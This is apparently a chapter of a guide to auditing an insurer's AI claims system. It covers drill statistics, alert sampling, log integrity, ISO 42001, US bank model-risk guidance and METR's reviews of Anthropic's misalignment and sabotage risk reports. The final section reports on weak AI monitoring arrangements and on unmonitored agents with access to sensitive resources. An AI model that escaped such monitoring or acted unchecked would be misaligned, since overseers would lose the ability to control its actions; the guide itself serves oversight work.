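| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

This result applies only to faults of the kind planted. A test with thirty misread dates doesn't measure how well handlers would notice a missing page. If the testers plant ten faults each of three kinds and handlers catch all of them, the upper limit on the miss rate is 25.9% for each kind. The 9.5% limit applies only to the average miss rate over that mixture, which may not resemble the mixture of real faults.

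The calculation also fails if the 30 faults are nearly identical. A handler who recognises the first will recognise the rest, so the drill effectively tests only one. Testers also tend to plant errors that are easy to write, which may be easier to spot than real ones. They can instead reuse real errors that a handler once missed, with the names changed.

Rehearsals of rare events give even weaker statistical evidence. Five shutdowns in a row within the time limit are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. No organisation will rehearse a full shutdown 300 times to prove it is reliable, so most of its confidence has to come from understanding how the switch works and testing each part many times. A failed rehearsal is more informative, because one failure proves that the switch can fail.

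### Do exercises improve real responses?

Nobody appears to have shown that organisations that rehearse AI failures handle real ones better. A study would have to follow many organisations for years, because each has few serious incidents. It would also be hard to isolate the effect of rehearsal, because organisations that choose to rehearse may be better run anyway.

Research on cybersecurity exercises mostly measures performance inside the exercise. Borchers and colleagues studied 23 teams, most of them students, in sessions of about 90 minutes. They compared the level of thinking each task required, from recalling a fact to creating a document, with the highest level shown in the team's emails. They scored the mismatch from 0 to 2, and each additional point cut the odds of completing the task by 35% (95% interval: 10% to 52%). The effect is weak in practice, because the measured factors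 together explained only about 4% of the variation in success. The researchers also gave the maximum mismatch score to teams that sent no email, so part of the effect may come from not emailing at all.

A model that used the text of emails and system logs as well as each team's recorded actions predicted success much better, with an AUROC of about 0.80. Such a model could help a facilitator see which team is in trouble, but its accuracy doesn't show that a team that succeeds in the exercise would succeed in a real attack.

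In the French exercises, Parenthoën and colleagues ran 15 half-day sessions and 13 full-day ones, and concluded that half a day was much too short for participants to learn a simulated computer network and then defend it. The final version lasts about seven hours, including 45 minutes to get to know the network. A discussion with no system to learn can be shorter, so this result does not count against the 60-minute formats. In some inexperienced organisations, managers failed to tell the technical team which services to restore first, and facilitators had to do so. The researchers say that the organisations differed too much for their results to be compared closely, and they do not report how any organisation handled a later attack.

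Medicine has better evidence because hospitals can count outcomes. Draycott and colleagues (2006), in *Does Training in Obstetric Emergencies Improve Neonatal Outcome?*, studied a hospital in Bristol that began training all its maternity staff together in simulated emergencies. The rate of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth fell from 86.6 to 44.6 per 10,000. The study compared one hospital before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. Lenguerrand and colleagues (2020) tested a similar programme in a randomised trial in 12 Scottish maternity units. They found no effect on the same kind of measure, and introducing the training locally was harder than they had expected.

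The two studies suggest that rehearsal can help when whole teams practise often on the equipment they will use, but that buying a training programme does not guarantee this. The comparison with AI is loose because midwives rehearse a few well-understood emergencies with known treatments, while the insurer's next fault may be of a kind nobody has seen. Exercises are more likely to help the insurer with steps common to most faults, such as reaching the right person, holding back the letters and saving the logs.

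The insurer therefore has reason to run exercises even without proof that they improve performance in general. If nine people learn in an hour's discussion that the deputy cannot authorise a stop, the insurer has found a defect using nine hours of staff time, plus preparation. That benefit is easy to verify, but it is uncertain whether exercises also make people calmer or quicker.

### Staged scenarios, advance warning and unfinished fixes

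Any scenario is simpler than a real incident, because information arrives in order, colleagues are in the same room and nobody's job is at risk. The writer also knows the answer and tends to choose faults that the organisation has already thought about. The insurer can reduce this problem by taking scenarios from other organisations' incidents, asking a handler rather than a manager to write one, and leaving the cause unresolved. It cannot eliminate the problem, so it should give good results less weight than bad ones.

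Advance warning of a drill makes results look better. Suppose handlers catch 29 of 30 planted faults in a week when they expect a drill, and 22 of 30 in a week when they don't. The second figure better reflects ordinary work. Staff should know that drills take place and what the safeguards are, but not the dates. For a first tabletop exercise or a full shutdown, the insurer should announce the date, because surprise adds risk and the aim is to find basic gaps.

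A successful exercise can do harm if managers take it as proof that the system is safe and then cut monitoring or give the agent more authority. The written result should therefore state the kind and number of faults planted, the model version and the staff on duty. The result is out of date once there is an update or a change of team.

The most damaging failure is not fixing the problems an exercise reveals. In July 2004, US officials rehearsed their response to a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, that flooded New Orleans. The exercise exposed large gaps in plans for rescue and shelter, but the federal emergency agency postponed follow-up workshops for lack of money. The plans were still incomplete when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later.

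At the insurer, the chief operating officer should receive a monthly list of overdue fixes, and an auditor can later check the records. A fix is complete when staff have successfully repeated the part of the exercise that failed. If the deputy could not authorise a stop in March, the controller should ring the deputy in April, on a day when the chief operating officer is away, and ask for one, even if the policy has since been updated.

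## How monitoring, escalation and exercises are audited

The controller calls the deputy in April to check one fix. An audit checks the whole process in the same way, from the first signal to the last corrected claim, and the auditor has no part in running that process.

### Design and operation

An auditor checks whether a procedure could work if everyone followed it, and whether people did follow it. Suppose the burst-pipe fault lasted ten days. If the insurer charted only the refusal rate for all claims, staff could have followed the procedure perfectly and still missed the fault, because that rate rose by only 0.72 percentage points. In that case the design was wrong, and the insurer needs a new chart. If the insurer charted water damage separately, but nobody opened the first evening's alert until the following week, the design was sound but the operation failed, and the insurer needs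 better staffing or supervision.

Auditors usually test the design of the rules first, since there is little point in checking whether staff obeyed a rule that cannot work. They can read the escalation table, follow an invented alert through it and ask what happens if neither the chief operating officer nor the deputy can be reached. To check whether staff follow the rules, auditors need records from a longer period, because staff may follow a rule on the day of the audit after ignoring it for months.

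The two questions sometimes overlap. When analysts miss the two-hour deadline for many alerts, the fault may lie in the rule rather than in careless work. If all the late alerts arrived at weekends and the insurer has no weekend analyst, the rule was never workable.

The insurer will find the same distinction in its provider's paperwork. Many software companies give customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accountancy firm assesses controls over security and related matters but does not measure how often the model is right. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, so the contract manager should ask for that one.

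### Who does the checking

| Who | What they check | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Claims department, which runs the system | Alerts, daily measures and its own corrections | Every fault it reports counts against its results |
| Risk function, including the compliance officer | Whether the limits suit the risk and the department keeps to them | It helped set the limits, so it would be criticising its own work |
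| Internal audit | Whether the claims department and the risk function do their jobs | The insurer employs the auditors, who may later want a job in a department they have criticised |
| Outside auditors | Whatever the contract or standard covers | The insurer pays them and can choose another firm next year |

Internal audit should report to a committee of the board and not to the chief operating officer, who decides on level 3 alerts and so is among those being audited. Under professional standards, internal auditors may not assess work they were responsible for in the previous twelve months. If an auditor helped the head of claims choose thresholds in spring, a colleague should audit those thresholds in autumn.

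The people most independent of the claims department also know the least about claims. An outside auditor with two weeks on site may miss an odd refusal that a handler would recognise at once. The auditor can ask handlers to explain a file, but should choose which files to look at without their help.

### The inventory and the traffic

The audit of the insurer starts with its list of AI systems, because a system missing from the list probably has no baseline, owner or triggers. Suppose the list contains nine systems, but the provider's invoices show eleven API keys, the passwords that let software use the model. The sales team has been using one of the two extra keys to draft replies to complaints. Invoices don't show the browser extensions and staff members' personal accounts mentioned in American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*,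 so an auditor would have to look for those in network records and interviews.

A system can be on the list and still go partly unmonitored. Anthropic has classifiers that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they did not run on conversations with the company's contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. A classifier that isn't running raises no alerts, so an auditor who read every alert from those eleven months would not have found the gap. Comparing the number of conversations the model handled with the number the classifiers checked would have exposed it. If the insurer settled 300,000 claims in a month and its monitoring software holds results for 291,000, the auditor needs to find out what happened to the other 9,000.

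### Following alerts from signal to closure

The insurer's detector for single claims raises 27 alerts a day, or about 9,900 a year. The auditor draws a random sample of these and asks for the files at short notice, so nobody has time to tidy them. Before opening any, the auditor writes down what will count as a failure, because a plausible explanation makes a late reply easy to excuse.

| Question about each alert | Evidence |
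|---|---|
| When did the clock start? | The monitoring software's own timestamp |
| Did the analyst respond in time? | The access log for the claims concerned |
| Was the severity rating right? | A second rating by the auditor, who has not seen the first |
| Did the right person decide? | The escalation table and that day's rota |
| Did containment take effect? | The log of where each claim went |
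| Was there good reason to close the record? | The claims themselves, read again |

Wherever possible, the evidence should come from a source other than the alert's own record. In the burst-pipe case, the engineer's diversion of water-damage claims might be recorded at 20:15, while the first diverted claim appears in the routing log at 22:50. Perhaps the engineer gave the command at 20:15 and it failed. An auditor who read only the alert's record would have passed the diversion.

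Suppose the auditor examines 60 alerts and finds that staff handled all of them properly. If staff mishandled 5% of alerts, the probability of a clean sample would be

0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046, or 4.6%

The auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%, by the same reasoning as for planted faults. A rate near 5% could still mean some 480 mishandled alerts a year. A random sample is also a poor way to check the most serious cases. If 30 of the year's alerts went to the chief operating officer, a sample of 60 has only a 17% chance of including one, so the auditor should read all 30.

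### Looking for alerts that never happened

Those 60 clean files provide no evidence about faults that raised no alert. The detector that raised the alerts catches seven of the ten serious faults that occur each day. The other three, or about 1,100 a year, leave no record for the auditor to sample, so the auditor would miss them even after reading all 9,900 alerts.

The auditor has to start from a source other than the alert log, such as complaints and successful appeals. Suppose a search of the year's complaints turns up 40 confirmed serious faults, and 28 of these are also in the alert log. The detector's estimated catch rate is then 70%, with a 95% range of about 55% to 82%. This estimate assumes that the faults customers complain about are as easy to detect as the rest, which may not be true.

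The handlers' daily reviews are better evidence because they cover a random 200 claims a day, or 73,000 a year. If one claim in a thousand has a serious fault, the year's sample should contain about 73 such claims. If the detector flagged 51 of them, the estimate is again 70%, but with a margin of error of about ten percentage points and without the bias of relying on complaints. The estimate still depends on handlers recognising faults.

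The log may also be missing alerts that the chart should have triggered. The auditor can recalculate the daily count of water-damage refusals from the raw records, list every day on which it passed the three-sigma limit of 68, and check the log for an alert for each one. If an alert is missing, either the software failed to send it or someone deleted it.

### Measures, logs and thresholds

Recalculating a measure also checks the figure that managers see. Suppose the dashboard shows 240 errors in a month's 6,000 reviewed claims, or 4%, but the raw log contains 312, or 5.2%. Team leaders in the claims department had reclassified the other 72 as correct after discussing them with the reviewers. Some of those changes may have been right, so the auditor reads all 72. Even if every change was right, the department under review should not make the final decision on its own error rate.

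These audits rely on logs that nobody has altered. The auditor lists everyone with administrator rights, then asks an engineer to try to change and delete records in a test copy with the same settings. The attempts should fail and appear in the log. Many systems also give each record a hash, a short code calculated from the record's contents and the previous record's hash. If someone alters a record from June, its recalculated hash no longer matches the one used to calculate the next record's hash. A person with full access could recalculate every hash from that record onward, so the insurer should send the latest hash each day to someone outside the company, who can later compare it with the log. A hash chain can show that a record has not changed since it was written, but not that it was accurate.

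The auditor then reviews the triggers that people overrode. The signatures, reasons and expiry times are quick to check. Finding out what happened after each override takes longer but is more informative. If managers overrode a trigger 20 times and a real fault emerged in eight of those cases, they are overriding it too readily, even if every form is complete.

Changed thresholds get less attention than overrides because someone has to make the change only once. Suppose that in May someone raised the limit for water-damage refusals from 68 a day to 85 "to reduce noise". The auditor applies the old limit to the months since and finds eleven days with 69 to 85 refusals. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such day a year, so the noise was probably a fault that the new limit hid. Whoever approved the change should have seen this calculation before approving it.

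Finally, the auditor reviews the list of fixes from last year's exercises. For example, managers may have marked 21 of the 24 fixes as complete when the only evidence for six of them is a revised policy. Those six go back on the open list, and the auditor should watch at least one of the repeat tests in person.

The head of claims can comment on the draft report but not edit it, and any disagreement goes to the board's committee alongside the finding.

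### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

Few ordinary deployers publish their audits, so the best examples come from government. In May 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit published *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government*. The algorithms ranged from simple rules to more complex models and helped officials with tasks such as assessing benefit applications. The auditors checked each one against basic requirements they had published the year before, which covered governance, the model and its data, privacy, and general IT controls such as access rights.

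Three of the nine algorithms met all the requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks including poor control over the algorithm's performance, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias. Two other bodies had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing with the supplier on who was responsible for what. The insurer's own contract could easily have the same gap.

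The Court chose systems that affect citizens rather than a random sample, so six out of nine is not an estimate of the failure rate across government. It also did the audit before language models were widely used. But most of the failures had little to do with the algorithm's sophistication, and a deployer of any AI system could check for them.

### What an ISO certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. Four of its requirements concern monitoring, escalation and exercises.

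| Requirement | What the insurer would have to show |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and measurement | It has decided what to measure, how and when, and who evaluates the results |
| Internal audit | Impartial auditors check at planned intervals whether the system meets the standard and the insurer's own rules, and whether it works in practice |
| Management review | Senior managers regularly consider the results, including audit findings, and decide what to change |
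| Correction | After a failure, staff deal with the consequences, look for the cause, fix it and check that the fix worked |

The standard sets no error rates or deadlines. An insurer that charted only its overall refusal rate could formally satisfy the first requirement, although a good auditor would ask why it thought that chart was enough. An annex lists more specific controls, including some on monitoring and event logs. An organisation can leave out a control if it records why.

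ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to the companies that issue the certificates. It adds to the general rules for certifiers, mainly by requiring auditors who understand AI and enough time for the work. Under those general rules, the first stage of a certification audit covers the documents and the organisation's readiness, and the second covers what staff do in practice. The certifier returns at least once a year and repeats the full audit after three years. It may not advise a client on the management system it certifies, and if it has carried out a client's internal audits, it must wait two years before certifying that client. The client still pays the certifier, but a national accreditation body can check the certifier's work, so a buyer should look for a certificate issued under accreditation.

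An accredited certificate is reasonable evidence that the organisation had a working system for managing AI when the auditors visited, within the certificate's stated scope, which may be one product or one office. It is not evidence that the model is accurate, that monitoring will catch the next fault or that the organisation complies with the AI Act. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. That August, three infrastructure faults affected Claude's answers for weeks before the company found them. The gap in the biological-weapons filters also opened while the certificate was in place, and lasted eleven months. Neither problem proves that the certifier made a mistake, because auditors sample the management system and do not test every filter on every stream of traffic.

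### The US bank guidance of April 2026

Banks have more experience auditing models than most organisations. From 2011, American banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2, issued jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* centres on "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. The insurer's compliance officer is independent of the claims department but may not understand the statistics. The engineer understands them but built half the system. An outside consultant might be expert and independent but lack the standing to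 get anyone to act on the report.

For monitoring, the guidance describes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes. If errors persist outside the bank's own performance thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. This also applies to models bought from a vendor, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret. Internal audit judges whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff carry out the policies, which are again the questions of design and operation. It generally does not repeat the validation. At the insurer, internal auditors would check that handlers decide their claims properly, including by recalculating one month's error rate, rather than decide another 200 claims a day themselves.

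Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", or simple rule-based software. If the insurer were an American bank, the guidance would not cover its language model or its fallback of fixed rules.

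### For and against leaving out generative AI

There is a good technical case for the exclusion. The guidance defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and its tests suit that kind of model. A bank can compare predicted loan defaults with actual ones, but there is no such outcome to check a customer letter against. The opinion article in American Banker concedes that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing thoughtful deployment. Another American Banker opinion article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that AI is changing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but insists that banks still have to face the risks. FINOS's *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), a blog post from an industry body for open-source financial software, calls the exclusion "not a retreat" but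 a chance for banks to help shape what comes next.

Critics object that the agencies removed one framework without replacing it. The first American Banker article recalls that banks' risk models produced confident but wrong results before the 2008 crisis. It warns that agents compound the problem, because one agent's output becomes the next one's input and a mistake can spread. It also questions whether an AI committee and a list of approved tools amount to control, since Enron had a risk committee and still failed. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

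The critics have the stronger argument, at least on principles. The pace of change is a reason not to prescribe particular tests, but a language model should still have a named owner, an independent challenger and limits set in advance, because none of these depend on how the model works. The guidance is partly consistent with this view, since it leaves banks to choose suitable controls for the tools it excludes. Excluding those tools also matters less in practice than it seems, because the guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers.

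By June 2026, bank examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners can do much with the tools they have.

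When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they promised to consult the industry about AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin accompanying the guidance, mentions a request for information that would cover generative and agentic AI "in the near future". The agencies had apparently not issued the request by early December 2026, almost eight months later.

The OCC has filled part of the gap on its own with a framework for its examiners, published after an executive order of 2 October (OCC, 2026). The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence", in line with the order. Its sixteen components include performance monitoring, testing, auditability and internal audit. The strength of the controls depends on what could go wrong and how much authority the system has, not on how advanced it is. A simple agent that can start payments may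 therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal notes. The framework guides examiners' judgement and binds only indirectly, and the OCC expects to revise it often. It covers only the banks the OCC supervises, so the exclusion still applies to banks supervised by the other two agencies.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models up to 15 July. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The report also covered an instance in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The independent evaluator METR reviewed the misalignment section and published its findings on 20 October.

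Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as "relatively lightweight". In the terms used above, they could assess the design of the company's argument, but its operation only as far as the company had described it. For two earlier METR reviews, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied other materials as well as an unredacted report.

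Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. An auditor at the insurer could reach a similar verdict after a year without a serious incident, if that year's claims had been easy and the monitoring had never been properly tested.

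Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring arrangements were weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based this on examples in the internal report that the company had left out of the public one, so the public can't see the evidence for their judgement. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts. After Anthropic commented, METR clarified some wording and improved part of the methodology, but changed none of its conclusions.

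Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply to these criticisms. Later in October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a long defence of the company's record in answer to another critic, Nathan Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces it.

A month before the review, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. Amodei had compared evaluators working inside AI companies to supervisors working inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

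The October review is some evidence against the harshest reading, since METR criticised Anthropic in public and Anthropic allowed it. But a veto matters even when the company doesn't use it, because readers see only the reviews a company has allowed, and reviewers know while they are writing that the company could block publication.

The terms have since changed. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). METR's next assessments, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, drew on extensive internal data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the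 July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Better access did not make the conclusions easier for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and an evaluator who sees more confidential material will have more to leave out. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. The insurer should give its outside auditors the same right in writing, and let only the board's committee dismiss them before they have reported.
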